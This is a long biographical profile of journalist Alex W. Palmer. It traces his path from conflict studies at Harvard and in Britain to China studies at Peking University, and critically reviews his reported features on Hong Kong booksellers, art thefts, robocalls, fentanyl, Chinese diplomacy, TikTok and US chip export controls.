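# Alex W. Palmer: career as a journalist on China, technology and geopolitics

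## Education and the move from conflict studies to China

Alex W. Palmer is an American magazine journalist best known for long reported features on China and for a July 2023 article on US controls on chip exports there. He is a contributing writer at *The New York Times Magazine* and is working on a book about the history of American intelligence in China, according to *Alex Palmer*, a short Arizona State University profile.

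Before turning to China, Palmer worked on conflict, poverty and the Middle East as a student. When Harvard's publications asked about his plans in 2012, the remarks they printed were about American foreign policy and did not mention China or journalism.

### Harvard and the Marshall Scholarship

Palmer majored in social studies at Harvard, a program that combines history, politics, economics and social theory, and graduated in 2012. He focused on conflict and ethics, according to *Alex W. Palmer*, the biography that accompanies his 2026 fellowship at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington.

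In the autumn of 2008, his first term, Palmer tried out for the *Harvard International Review*, a student-run journal of world affairs. Lee reported this in *Two Students Awarded Marshall Scholarships*, a November 2012 article in the student newspaper, *The Harvard Crimson*. She called him a "comper", campus slang for someone competing for a place in a student organisation. Aditya Balasubramanian, who tried out in the same term, became the journal's editor-in-chief. Lee mentioned no later post for Palmer, and his CNAS biography omits the journal, so the tryout is weak evidence of an early calling to publishing.

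His time abroad seems to have mattered more. Lee reported that he volunteered in refugee camps in Venezuela, Kenya and the West Bank over three summers. *Two named Marshall Scholars*, published in December 2012 by the Harvard Gazette, the university's news service, describes work with a theatre society in Bethlehem, in the West Bank, and at a refugee camp in Kenya, but does not mention Venezuela. The two accounts may well be consistent, since Bethlehem has refugee camps where a theatre group could have worked. Neither gives the years or the names of the organisations.

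Palmer told the Harvard Gazette that these experiences and his courses had led him to study how development and conflict are connected. Researchers in that field ask how much poverty and failing public services make violence more likely, and how much violence keeps a country poor. Palmer told Lee that a government facing a threat should think about security and also about whether children can still go to school and whether people have running water.

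A Marshall Scholarship paid for Palmer to continue his studies in the United Kingdom. The British government founded the award for American graduates in 1953 to commemorate American aid to Europe after the Second World War. Palmer and Balasubramanian were two of the 34 winners nationwide for 2013. Only the US Naval Academy matched Harvard's two winners, according to Harvard Magazine's *Two Harvardians named 2013 Marshall Scholars*. The scholarship covered two years of study, and the Marshall Commission could extend it for a third.

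When he won the award, Palmer told the Harvard Gazette, "My goal is to transform American foreign policy at the highest levels." He wanted to do so from a humanitarian and patriotic standpoint. He also hoped to encourage a more nuanced view of security and a better understanding of the complexity of violence.

Palmer sounds like a future official or adviser here, but the setting calls for some caution. The Marshall programme describes its scholars as their country's future leaders, and a new winner speaking to the university's news service has good reason to talk in those terms. Palmer also described an effect he wanted to have on the world without naming an occupation, whereas Balasubramanian, in the same article, said he wanted to be a development practitioner or an academic. The statement shows that Palmer was aiming at policy in 2012, but not that he had considered journalism and rejected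 it.

According to the Harvard Gazette, Palmer planned to take a one-year master's degree in conflict, security and development at King's College London, followed by a Master of Letters in Middle Eastern and Central Asian security studies at the University of St Andrews. Lee, writing at about the same time, reported that he was interested in St Andrews but open to other options. Harvard Magazine mentioned only King's.

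He carried out the first part and changed the second. CNAS lists an MA in conflict, security and development from King's and an MPhil in Middle Eastern history from Cambridge, but nothing from St Andrews. Palmer still studied the Middle East, but switched from security studies to history. He is now writing a history book, and in hindsight the switch looks like a step towards that work. However, none of these profiles gives a reason for it, and a degree in Middle Eastern history is also good preparation for a career in foreign policy.

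CNAS does not give dates for the two British degrees. Marshall Scholars in the 2013 class were to begin that autumn, so two one-year courses would have ended in the summer of 2015.

### Peking University and the Silk Road

In September 2015, Palmer joined the first class of the Yenching Academy, a new master's programme in China studies at Peking University. The academy held its opening ceremony on 12 September for 96 scholars from more than 30 countries, five of them from Harvard. Its account of the ceremony does not name Palmer, but CNAS places him in the inaugural class. A few months later, Zhao (2016) interviewed an Alex Palmer at the academy for the *China Daily* article *Scholars getting big picture of China*. He had a first degree from Harvard and master's degrees from two British universities, and the match with the CNAS biography leaves little doubt that this is the same man.

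The course was open to people without a background in the subject. Dartmouth College, which later sent a student and a recent graduate there, described it as a yearlong programme in English, combining the humanities and social sciences (Dartmouth was writing about the third cohort). Students chose among six fields:

- international relations and politics
- history and archaeology
- economics and management
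- law and society
- Chinese literature
- religion and philosophy

John Holden, the associate dean, compared the offering to a menu and told Zhao that it differed from a doctorate, which requires students to specialise. Someone trained on the Middle East could therefore begin studying China at master's level. Every member of the first cohort had a full scholarship. Neither CNAS nor Zhao says which field Palmer chose or how much Chinese he spoke when he arrived.

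The academy was also still taking shape when he joined. James Ashcroft, another member of the cohort, told Zhao that much had changed in response to students' comments during his first six or seven months. Holden admitted there was room for improvement and said the academy was working on smaller classes. At the cohort's graduation, a professor, Lu Yang, paid tribute to the students' courage in going first by calling them "the first crab-eaters", a phrase borrowed from the writer Lu Xun.

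Palmer's remarks to Zhao are the closest thing to his own account of his turn to China. He said that people outside the country tend to see it in simple, either-or terms, but that living there had shown him "a much more diverse, interesting and complicated society" whose people had their own lives and interests. He was also impressed by the people he had met and the academic opportunities.

This is limited evidence, because Palmer was describing what he learned after he arrived and did not tell Zhao why he had applied. He was also speaking to an English-language newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party controls, for a feature in which every student interviewed said something good about the academy. Yet his objection in 2016 to a crude understanding of a country is consistent with what he said in 2012, before he had any known connection with China, about wanting a less crude understanding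 of violence and security. These few remarks support little more than the conclusion that his subject had changed more than his approach. They do not show whether or when he gave up the idea of a career in policy.

It is also unclear when Palmer finished the course. Dartmouth described it as lasting a year, but Yenching Academy held the graduation ceremony for the 2015 cohort on 4 July 2017, almost two years after the opening. The academy's account of the ceremony names a few graduates, but not Palmer. CNAS confirms that he earned the degree but gives no year. He was still a student in February 2016, when Zhao's article appeared, and finished some time after that.

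At some point Palmer also travelled the Silk Road, the network of old trade routes between China and the Mediterranean, as a National Geographic Explorer. The National Geographic Society gives that title to people whose projects it funds. He went from Xi'an in western China through Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. CNAS describes this as the length of the Silk Road, though the places it names make up only the eastern part.

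The CNAS biography gives no date for the journey. It lists the journey after the Yenching degree, but short biographies do not always follow the order of events, and Zhao did not mention it in early 2016. The St Andrews degree that Palmer had in mind in 2012 covered Central Asia as well as the Middle East, so the journey took him from China into a region he had once meant to study. The journey may have come after his turn to China, so it cannot be assumed to be the cause.

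### First articles and freelance work

Palmer's earliest published work is harder to identify than his degrees. CNAS states that he wrote extensively on modern China at Peking University, but not whether this was journalism, academic work or both. It also lists articles on the websites of *The New Yorker* and *National Geographic*, separately from his work in *GQ*, *Smithsonian* and *The New Republic*. The website articles may be early work, since many writers start on magazine websites, which usually run more pieces than the print editions, at shorter length and shorter notice.

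CNAS gives no titles or dates for the articles, so it is only a guess that the web articles came first and that the one for *National Geographic* grew out of the Silk Road journey. Searching by name is also unreliable, because other writers publish as Alex Palmer and an article without the middle initial may be theirs.

The dates are firmer from 2018. Longform's *Alex W. Palmer*, the author page on a site that recommended magazine journalism, lists features in *GQ* in August 2018, *Wired* in March 2019 and *The New York Times Magazine* in October 2019. Longform selected articles it admired and did not compile complete bibliographies, so the list does not prove that *GQ* came first. Within two and a half years of Zhao's interview, though, Palmer had gone from studying in Beijing to writing long features for national magazines. The biographies do not cover who gave him his first commission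 or whether he looked for work in government beforehand.

Writing for three magazines in fourteen months is normal for a freelancer. A staff writer earns a salary and usually has to write for one publication, while a freelancer sells articles one at a time. The freelancer proposes a story to an editor, and if the editor commissions it, they agree on a fee, a length and often a travel budget. Reporting may then take months. If the story doesn't work out, the magazine may pay only part of the fee, and the writer has to find the next assignment alone. But a freelancer can offer each idea to whichever magazine suits it best.

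Palmer is a contributing writer at *The New York Times Magazine*, a position between these two. Contributing writers have a continuing relationship with a magazine but are usually not on its salaried staff. Their terms vary. Some have a contract for a set number of articles a year, while others have a looser understanding with an editor.

Contributing writers at *The New York Times Magazine* can also work for other publications. Palmer's colleague James Verini is a contributing writer at both the magazine and *National Geographic*, according to Penguin Random House's *James Verini*. Matthew Shaer, another contributing writer at the magazine, also writes regularly for *Esquire*, *The Atlantic* and *Harper's*, according to WGBH's *Matthew Shaer*. The essayist Sam Anderson, by contrast, describes himself on his *New York Times Magazine* page as a staff writer there since 2011.

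Palmer's output looks like Verini's and Shaer's. Besides the magazines already named, he has written for The Wire China, an online publication that covers Chinese business. Its contributor page, *Alex W. Palmer*, lists two articles. Such writers often need funding beyond magazine fees, because the fee for one article seldom covers a long project. Shaer is a fellow at New America, a Washington think tank, and Palmer received similar support from National Geographic. Neither CNAS nor ASU gives the year *The New York Times Magazine* made Palmer a contributing writer.

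## Magazine reporting on China, 2018 to 2021

Palmer's work between April 2018 and July 2021 includes six long features, five on China and one on American robocalls. He also wrote an article for The Wire China on the scientist Charles Lieber, which belongs with his technology reporting. The first of his long articles with a firm date appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* in April 2018. Longform's selection starts with his *GQ* article of August 2018.

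### Hong Kong's missing booksellers

"The Case of Hong Kong's Missing Booksellers" appeared in April 2018. It is about the disappearance, in late 2015, of five men connected with Causeway Bay Books, a Hong Kong shop that sold books critical of Chinese leaders. Mainland China bans such books, but they were legal in Hong Kong, where mainland police had no authority to make arrests.

Palmer built the story around Lam Wing-kee, who ran the shop. Shelf Awareness, a book-trade newsletter, summarised his account. Chinese police detained Lam on 24 October 2015 as he entered the mainland from Hong Kong. They kept him in solitary confinement and questioned him about his customers and about Mighty Current's anonymous authors. Mighty Current was the shop's sister publisher. He eventually confessed to illegal bookselling. After eight months, they told him he could go home if he told the Hong Kong police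 that nobody had abducted him, handed over computer files on customers and authors, and acted as an informer. Lam went back and called a press conference instead.

Kuhn (2016), in *Hong Kong Bookseller Describes Harrowing Ordeal With Chinese Police*, had already reported Lam's description of the blindfold, the handcuffs and five months in a tiny room under constant watch. Palmer added a history of Communist Party control over books going back to Mao, and followed what happened to the trade afterwards. When Lam vanished, large retailers, cafes and corner shops all over Hong Kong sold banned books. Within days, mainland-owned shops and frightened independents began removing them. Printers then refused sensitive work, and authors went quiet. Bao Pu, founder of another Hong Kong publisher, New Century Press, told Palmer that he was writing "a post-cremation obituary of these books".

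The bleak conclusion is that the detentions worked, even though one of the victims talked. The speed of the collapse is good evidence for this, since a slow fall in demand would not have emptied the shelves in a few days. Later events are also consistent with it. Lam fled to Taiwan in April 2019 and opened a new shop in Taipei a year later, after raising nearly NT$6 million (about US$200,000) from the public, according to Taipei Times (2020). His colleague Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen whom Chinese agents had seized for a second time in January 2018, received a ten-year sentence in February 2020, according to Geneva Summit's *Lam Wing-kee*.

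Palmer told the story as a guest on *The Daily*, the *New York Times* news podcast. The programme note for the episode, *Hong Kong's Missing Bookseller*, introduces him as "a Beijing-based writer" who had reported on China for the magazine. He was therefore working in the city where he had studied and, as a foreigner, needed a visa from the Chinese government, whose police he was describing.

### The art thefts and the question of state involvement

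In August 2018 *GQ* published "The Great Chinese Art Heist", in which Palmer asked whether the Chinese government was behind a series of thefts of Chinese art from European museums from 2010 onwards. It is the most widely discussed of the six features and the one that needs the most care. ArtfixDaily's *GQ Investigates the Rise in Chinese Art Thefts Worldwide* (2018) lists the thefts in order: the Chinese Pavilion at Drottningholm, the Swedish royal residence, then the KODE museum in Bergen, Norway, which thieves robbed twice, then university museums in Durham and Cambridge. The Château de Fontainebleau, near Paris, followed in 2015.

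He described his reporting in *Once Plundered By Colonialists, Chinese Art Is Being Stolen Back*, an interview with the public radio programme Here & Now. He had visited KODE, where a new security director was rebuilding the museum's defences and the Chinese rooms were still shut. He said the thieves worked fast and followed a plan, setting cars on fire to draw the police away or coming down on ropes through a glass ceiling. Security footage from at least one theft showed that they knew exactly which objects they wanted.

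Palmer also showed that powerful people in China wanted such objects back. British and French troops looted the Old Summer Palace in Beijing in 1860, and the Communist Party presents the return of lost art as proof that it has ended a "century of humiliation" by foreign powers. Palmer said that the government began sending research teams to Western museums in 2009 to look for looted pieces, and that some of the European museums on their route were later burgled. Artnet News' *A Controversy Is Brewing in China Over a New Hollywood Film* connects the 2009 visits he described with China Poly Group, a state-run conglomerate.

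The claim that the recovery campaign caused the thefts is an inference, for which Palmer had three main grounds. The thefts began the year after the visits. The thieves passed over more valuable art for pieces tied to China's defeats. And Beijing said little about the burglaries while maintaining that it wanted the art returned.

Ordinary criminals stealing for rich collectors would have left much the same evidence. Buyers from mainland China were, by Palmer's account, paying $30 million or $60 million at auction for works with the right history, and many of the best pieces would never come up for sale. That would be enough motive for theft without an order from the state. Palmer allowed for this explanation and told Here & Now that "there could be free agents".

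In two of the cases, a British court had already sentenced the culprits. Fourteen men went to prison for thefts that included the Durham and Cambridge burglaries, as Bailey reported in *‘Rathkeale Rovers’ gang jailed over £57m UK museums thefts* (2016). The gang, nicknamed after the Irish town of Rathkeale, stole both Chinese artefacts and rhino horn between November 2011 and April 2012, and the judge called the operation "serious organised crime", according to the Museums Association's *Rathkeale Rovers gang jailed for thefts* (2016). One of the men, an intermediary in London, found the buyers and often travelled to Hong Kong, according to The Journal.

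Bailey (2016), in *Criminal gang convicted of stealing antiquities and rhino horn from UK museums*, described a gang that stole for a growing Chinese black market. Rhino horn and Chinese jade both sell for high prices in China, but a campaign to recover looted heritage would have no reason to take rhino horn. The convictions do not solve the burglaries in Sweden, Norway and France, but they show that private demand could produce this kind of theft by itself. The theory of a heritage campaign also requires a more uniform haul than the one from Fontainebleau, which ArtReview (2015) reported included Chinese pieces, a Tibetan mandala and a replica of a crown that the King of Siam had offered to Napoleon III.

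Another clue was a rumour that one of the missing works had turned up on display at a Shanghai airport. According to The Mary Sue's *The Real-Life Art Heist Mystery* (2022), diplomatic worries quickly ended that line of inquiry. Even if the rumour was true, it would not show who had ordered the theft.

Some readers took a question Palmer had raised for a finding. Within days of publication, Afropunk's *the chinese hired thieves to take back looted art from european museums* (2018) stated it as fact in its headline. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, later wrote that the article "appeared to hint" at Poly's involvement, which is roughly accurate.

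Jiang Yingchun, the general manager of Poly's cultural arm, Poly Culture Group, rejected the suggestion. "It is nonsense!" he told the *Global Times*, a newspaper under Communist Party control. "Their suspicion is groundless." He added that the company reserved the right to take legal action against *GQ*. Artnet News repeated his remarks three years later and mentioned no lawsuit. Jiang's denial is weak evidence of innocence, since it came from the company under suspicion and appeared in a party newspaper, but he did not have to prove anything, and the public evidence of Poly's involvement never went beyond timing and motive.

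In March 2021, ArtfixDaily's *'The Great Chinese Art Heist' Will Be Directed By Jon M. Chu* (2021) relayed a report that Chu, the director of *Crazy Rich Asians*, would adapt Palmer's article for Warner Bros. The comedian Jimmy O. Yang signed on to write and produce with Jessica Gao and Ken Cheng, his partners in a production company, according to Conversations About Her's *Jon M. Chu To Direct ‘The Great Chinese Art Heist’*. Zhu Qirui, an entertainment commentator and former reporter in Beijing, called the plan a Western ploy to discredit China. The film seems to have made little progress since. The Movie Browser's *The Great Chinese Art Heist*, a database entry last updated in November 2025, listed no cast or release date.

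Grace D. Li's novel *Portrait of a Thief* (2022) has the same theme. In it, a Chinese billionaire recruits five Chinese American students to steal looted art back from Western museums, and a shadowy China Poly Group plays a part. The Mary Sue credits Palmer's article with bringing the real thefts to the attention of people outside the art world.

### Robocalls and fentanyl

Palmer's next two features are detective stories, each centred on an investigator. The first, "On the Trail of the Robocall King", ran in *Wired* in March 2019 and is not about China. Robocalls are automated phone calls that play a recorded message. Palmer said in the AARP podcast episode *FCC and TripAdvisor Take Down the Robocall King* that he got so many of them that he began to wonder who made them and how the business made money.

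The travel site TripAdvisor learned in October 2015 that somebody was selling holidays by robocall in its name. Its fraud investigator, who works under the pseudonym Fred Garvin, collected complaints from online forums, then received one of the calls himself and traced the scheme to sales centres in Mexico. One company there gave him the first name and phone number of the American who placed its calls, Adrian Abramovich of Miami. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, had meanwhile identified the same man while tracing a flood of calls that jammed a pager network for hospital staff. The FCC had the phone companies' records, which TripAdvisor needed. It could not listen in on calls, so it needed TripAdvisor's knowledge of the sales pitch and its list of people who had heard it.

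The FCC identified Abramovich as the source of 96,758,223 illegal calls, a figure that Longreads highlighted when it recommended the article. He made them in three months of 2016, about a million a day. The regulator fined him $120 million, its largest fine until then. That is roughly $1.24 a call, when a call could cost as little as four cents to place, and would be a powerful deterrent if robocallers paid such fines. Palmer said in the second episode, AARP's *Robocalls Tricked Consumers into Buying Vacation Packages*, that the government usually collects very little and that Abramovich was negotiating a far smaller settlement.

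Palmer found Abramovich's address in an online database and went to his door. Over two days Abramovich wavered about whether to talk, because his lawyer had advised against it, but he showed Palmer a home office full of memorabilia of film villains and complained that the authorities had grouped him with real scammers. Fortune's *Man Accused of 97 Million Robocalls Fights $120 Million Fine* (2018) reported that he had made the same argument to the US Senate in April 2018, saying, "I am not the kingpin of robocalling that is alleged." The visit gave readers Abramovich's own defence, which TripAdvisor and the FCC had no reason to provide. The newsletter NextDraft's *Robo Cop* also recommended the piece.

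"The China Connection" followed in *The New York Times Magazine* in October 2019. Its subject is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that can kill in tiny amounts. Longform put the reading time at 50 minutes, compared with 20 for the *Wired* article. Newser's *A Teen's 2015 OD Death Had Link to Something Much Bigger* (2019) summarises the story, which begins with the death of Bailey Henke, aged 18, in Grand Forks, North Dakota, in January 2015. Overdoses were mounting in the town, and officials did not know where the drug came from. A friend of Henke's took what was left of the fentanyl that had killed him, and the paramedics who came for her had to step over his bloodstain.

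The other strand follows Mike Buemi, a Drug Enforcement Administration agent in Florida who had been looking at China as a source of the party drug MDMA since 2013. He noticed pills containing acetyl fentanyl, a close relative of fentanyl, in one Chinese seller's catalogue. He suspected that the same ring was shipping both drugs to South Florida, so he ordered some of each. The route of 50 pills from China through Canada led him to a prison in Quebec and then to Zaron Bio-tech, a Shanghai company that allegedly made the fentanyl that killed Henke.

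Palmer also explained why the trade had grown so fast. Fentanyl is entirely synthetic, so traffickers need no poppy fields. A kilogram of heroin brings about $80,000 in profit, whereas a kilogram of fentanyl, mixed with heroin, can make pills worth millions. At those margins, a supplier can afford to lose many parcels to customs.

US prosecutors announced charges in October 2017 against Jian Zhang, the man they linked to Zaron, but China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and no American jury has heard the allegations. The part of the story based on Buemi's own purchases is better supported than the final link to the factory.

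The market was also changing as Palmer published. China had banned fentanyl and many of its variants in May 2019, and the illicit trade in them fell significantly. More than a year later, NPR (2020) found that Chinese sellers had moved to newer variants and to the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and were shipping to Mexican cartels as well as directly to customers. Palmer's article is therefore best read as an account of the trade in the mid-2010s, when North American buyers could order the finished drug from a Chinese catalogue. Longform and NextDraft's *China Shop Til You Drop* both recommended the article on 17 October 2019.

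### A conglomerate and a diplomat

The *GQ* article did not settle how an outsider can tell whether a Chinese company is acting for itself or for the state. Palmer returned to that question in "Deep State, Inc.", the cover story of The Wire China on 21 February 2021. The article opens in September 2019, when Peter Kenilorea Jr., a Solomon Islands politician, came across a photograph on Facebook of an agreement between a provincial governor and executives of the China Sam Enterprise Group.

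The agreement covered Tulagi, an island with a deep natural harbour that Britain, Japan and the United States each used as a base in the first half of the twentieth century. Braddock (2019) reported in *Solomon Islands deal with Chinese developer highlights Pacific tensions* that Central Province gave the company an exclusive five-year development lease on Tulagi and the islands around it, renewable for 75 years, and planned a special economic zone there. The parties signed on 22 September, within days of the Solomon Islands switching diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China. The agreement alarmed the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and in October the Solomon Islands' national government declared it unlawful.

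Palmer used the failed deal to describe a type of company. *Sam I Am* (2021), the Wire China newsletter that introduced the article, summarised his argument that Sam Group belongs to a little understood class of firms, neither clearly private nor clearly public, that often work alongside Beijing and sometimes on its behalf. This claim is more careful than the one *GQ* had suggested, because it does not require a secret order. A company that expects the government to welcome a foothold in the Pacific can pursue one on its own initiative and seek official backing later. But a single failed deal cannot show how common such firms are or how often the state backs them.

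The last of the six features, "The Man Behind China's Aggressive New Voice", profiled the diplomat Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry. *The New York Times Magazine* published it in July 2021. On 30 November 2020, Zhao had posted on Twitter an artist's fabricated image of an Australian soldier holding a bloody knife to the throat of an Afghan child. Scott Morrison, the Australian prime minister, called the post repugnant and demanded an apology, which China refused to give. The insult was hard to dismiss because an Australian military inquiry had reported earlier in November that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 Afghans.

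Zhao had built his following while at the Chinese embassy in Pakistan, on a platform that China blocks. In July 2019 he quarrelled publicly with Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, over race in Washington. The ministry promoted him soon afterwards. In March 2020 he suggested that the US Army might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. Journalists called this style "wolf warrior" diplomacy, after a pair of Chinese action films. Palmer presented Zhao as the official who had done most to make it the ministry's standard approach.

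Zhao's influence on Chinese diplomacy is debatable. His superiors promoted him after his quarrels, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had been urging officials to show more fighting spirit, so Zhao may just have been quick to see what would please them. In January 2023 the ministry moved him from his job as spokesman to a department that handles land and sea borders, which suggests he was easier to replace than the profile's title implies.

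### From single cases to larger systems

Palmer usually approaches a large subject through one person, such as a bookseller, a fraud investigator, a drug agent or a politician looking at Facebook. How well this works depends on what connects that person to the larger subject. Buemi bought the pills and followed them, and the FCC had evidence for every one of Abramovich's calls. In the feature on museum thefts, nobody could lead Palmer from the thefts to a buyer in China, and its larger claim has the least support of any of the features.

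Five of the six features also follow Chinese power or money across a border, into Hong Kong, European museums, an American town, a Pacific island and an Australian political dispute. Such stories suit a reporter who can travel, and they depend less on living in China than a feature about life there would.

Palmer may no longer have lived in Beijing by the end of this period. *The Daily* placed him there in 2018, but his contributor page at The Wire China describes him as a writer in Washington, D.C. The page is undated, but it lists "Deep State, Inc.", so its current version dates from February 2021 or later. China expelled American reporters from three newspapers, including *The New York Times*, in March 2020, but there is no evidence linking this to any move by Palmer, who may have left well before then.

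## Technology reporting, the 2023 article on chip controls, and work since

Palmer started writing about technology before he profiled Zhao Lijian. In September 2020, *The Wire China* published his article on Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom the FBI had arrested early that year. He later wrote two longer articles for *The New York Times Magazine*, one in December 2022 on TikTok and one in July 2023 on American controls on chip exports.

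### A chemist and an app

Palmer's "Hidden Talents", published in The Wire China on 13 September 2020, opens with a dinner at a hotel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 2019. Chemists had come from around the world for a one-day symposium that Harvard's chemistry department held in honour of Lieber, its chair and a leading figure in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. In 2020, FBI agents led him out of his Harvard office in handcuffs, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

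Lieber's case centred on the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruits scientists who work abroad. The Wire China's *Back to School* (2020), the newsletter that introduced Palmer's article, explained that Lieber was a likely Nobel winner by 2008, when the programme was little known, and that his standing made him a tempting recruit. US prosecutors had come to describe the programme as a channel for stealing intellectual property and moving technology illegally.

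The prosecutors did not charge Lieber with either of those things. Joining a recruitment programme is not in itself a crime, as CSET points out. They accused him of lying about his part in it and hiding the money. *Scientists as Spies*, an academic article, lists a salary of $50,000 a month, $150,000 a year for living expenses and a $1.5 million grant to set up a laboratory at Wuhan University of Technology. A jury found him guilty in December 2021, fifteen months after Palmer's article. The prosecution did not have to prove that any secret technology had reached China, so the case provides little evidence of how much harm the programme did.

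After writing about a scientist, Palmer covered a consumer product in "How TikTok Became a Diplomatic Crisis". In August 2020, the Trump administration had ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The administration feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or spread propaganda.

In part of his article, Palmer explained how ByteDance's software became so good at holding people's attention. A 2024 essay in The New York Review of Books quotes his account of Toutiao, the company's earlier news app. Toutiao recorded what each user tapped, how long they stayed and where they paused, and used this to choose what to show them next. Palmer called this a virtuous cycle, in which "more users meant more data; more data meant a smarter algorithm", and the smarter algorithm attracted more users.

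By 2016 Toutiao had 78 million daily users, who spent an average of 74 minutes a day on it. A year later ByteDance paid a billion dollars for Musical.ly, a lip-synching app with 60 million users, and merged it into TikTok. Palmer's cycle helps explain the price, since new users also brought new data, but it doesn't explain how an app gets its first few million users. For that, Palmer points to the timing of ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, who turned to smartphones just as China was becoming the world's largest market for them.

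The cycle also shows why the dispute was so hard to settle. The record of users' habits that made TikTok enjoyable also worried American officials, and a sale would have meant handing over the algorithm. In 2020 Chinese regulators introduced an export control of their own, requiring companies to get permission before selling that kind of technology to foreign investors.

### A small office and a 139-page rule

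Export controls are government rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad, to whom, and with what licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most controls on products with both civilian and military uses. On 7 October 2022, it issued rules limiting China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them.

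Palmer's article on these rules, "'An Act of War': Inside America's Silicon Blockade Against China", came out on 12 July 2023. He wrote that the 139 pages of jargon and technical detail "amounted to a declaration of economic war on China", and that this was all the more remarkable because the office behind them was obscure. The passage appears in the programme note for the audio version on The New York Times' *The Sunday Read*.

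Palmer reported that BIS had a budget of just over $140 million and about 350 agents and officers. He put the price of a single machine from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest patterns on chips, at about $150 million, more than the bureau's annual budget. Large chip companies have too much to lose to ignore an American rule, even one from such a small bureau. But catching smugglers and front companies takes investigators, and 350 people is not many for a worldwide trade.

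Palmer described how chips work in an interview on the daily news podcast Today, Explained in early August 2023. A chip is a piece of silicon carved with transistors, tiny switches that turn on or off to represent the ones and zeros of computing. In the late 1950s, engineers made transistors by hand, with a few on each chip. The main chip in a new iPhone has perhaps 20 billion, each the size of a virus.

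No country makes such chips alone. American companies dominate the software for designing them, ASML builds the machines that print them, Japanese firms supply essential materials, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does much of the manufacturing. Palmer called points in this supply chain "choke points" because a government that controls one of them can stop the whole process. He said blueprints are not enough to get around them, because chipmaking depends on know-how that engineers gain over decades of working with the machines.

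### The reach of American law

Ordinary export controls apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them, so ordinary US controls don't cover a chip that a factory in Taiwan sells to a customer in China. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, even if the finished product contains no American parts.

The Trump administration applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 2020. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official who works at CSET, told Palmer that the rule had virtually cut Huawei off from semiconductors and had brought all the world's chips under American law, since no foundry works without at least some American equipment, according to CSET. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Wolf added that one American tool among a hundred foreign ones is enough to bring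 a factory's output under the rule.

Palmer's phrase about all the world's chips describes how far American jurisdiction can extend, but not every sale needs Washington's approval. He explained on the podcast that the October 7 restrictions depend on the chip's use, its buyer and where it is made. A Taiwanese chip for a German washing machine may be made with American tools and still ship without a licence.

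Huawei's decline showed what the US government could do to one company. Huawei's share of the smartphone market fell from 18 per cent in 2020 to 2 per cent by 2022, and its revenue fell by nearly a third in 2021, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *New York Times publishes graphic details of US hi-tech war with China* (2023), which summarises Palmer's article in detail. The October 7 controls applied the same kind of pressure to a whole field. Gregory C. Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Palmer, "The Trump administration went after companies. The Biden administration is going after industries."

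The United States still needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, which controlled choke points of their own. If their companies had kept selling to China, the American bans would have been nearly useless. In January 2023, the Biden administration persuaded both governments to adopt similar controls. The need for their help qualifies Wolf's description of American law as covering the planet. A chip factory cannot easily do without American tools, but a foreign toolmaker may be able to sell machines that contain little American technology.

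### Military purpose and economic effect

The Biden administration defended the controls on national security and human rights grounds. Advanced chips power the AI systems that could help China modernise its weapons, and Palmer told Today, Explained that surveillance centres in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, ran on American chips. He also pointed to a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who wanted the United States to have the largest possible lead in advanced technology after years of being content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals.

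Palmer thought the controls would affect much more than the Chinese military. He wrote that they "essentially seek to eradicate, root and branch, China's entire ecosystem of advanced technology". Allen told him that the United States wanted to affect China's AI industry and that "the semiconductor stuff is the means to that end". Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official at CNAS, said the government had identified key technologies in which China should not advance, and that these happened to be "the areas that will power future economic growth and development" (Palmer, 2023, *‘An Act of War’*).

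Allen was describing an aim, while Kilcrease was describing an overlap between the technologies the government chose and those that drive growth. That overlap does not show that the government chose them to slow growth. Palmer's phrase about eradicating an ecosystem is a stronger claim than either, because it attributes a purpose and applies it to all of China's advanced technology.

On the podcast a few weeks later, he was more measured about the controls. He said they affected only the top one or two per cent of the chip market, and he did not doubt the administration's reasons. But he said chips are so fundamental that restricting them "is inevitably an economic move as well". He compared this to Saudi Arabia cutting off all oil to the United States because fighter jets and tanks use it, even though the rest of the economy does too. Similarly, a chip that helps train a missile system can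 also help researchers identify cancers or develop drugs.

The comparison explains how a military justification can be sincere even when the economic damage is large. But it exaggerates the immediate damage. An oil embargo would stop cars and lorries within weeks, while the October 7 controls left China free to buy the great majority of chips. The harm would come later, if Chinese companies could not train competitive AI systems.

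The article's title makes the controls sound more like an attack than most of its sources did. The phrase came from C. J. Muse, a semiconductor analyst at Evercore ISI, an investment research firm. He told Palmer that if someone had described the rules to him five years earlier, he would have called them an act of war. Muse was measuring how far American policy had moved, and the headline drops his "if". (Editors, rather than writers, usually have the last word on a magazine's headlines.)

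### The warning that the policy might backfire

Palmer wrote that the controls could handicap China for a generation if they succeeded, but might backfire spectacularly if they failed, "hastening the very future the United States is trying desperately to avoid".

Kilcrease gave him a reason to take the danger seriously. "We've removed choice," she said. Before the controls, "they" (apparently Chinese companies and officials) could choose between national resilience and commercial motives. A Chinese company that could buy the best foreign chip had little reason to buy a worse domestic one, whatever its government wanted. Once it could no longer buy the foreign chip, its money would go to Chinese suppliers, which could use it to improve. The controls would then have helped create the independent Chinese industry they were meant to hold back.

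The argument's strength depends on how quickly Chinese suppliers can catch up, and Palmer's reporting gives reasons to expect that to take a long time. They would have to replace machines and know-how that companies in several countries had taken decades to develop. Money and a captive market help, but the suppliers would still need experience.

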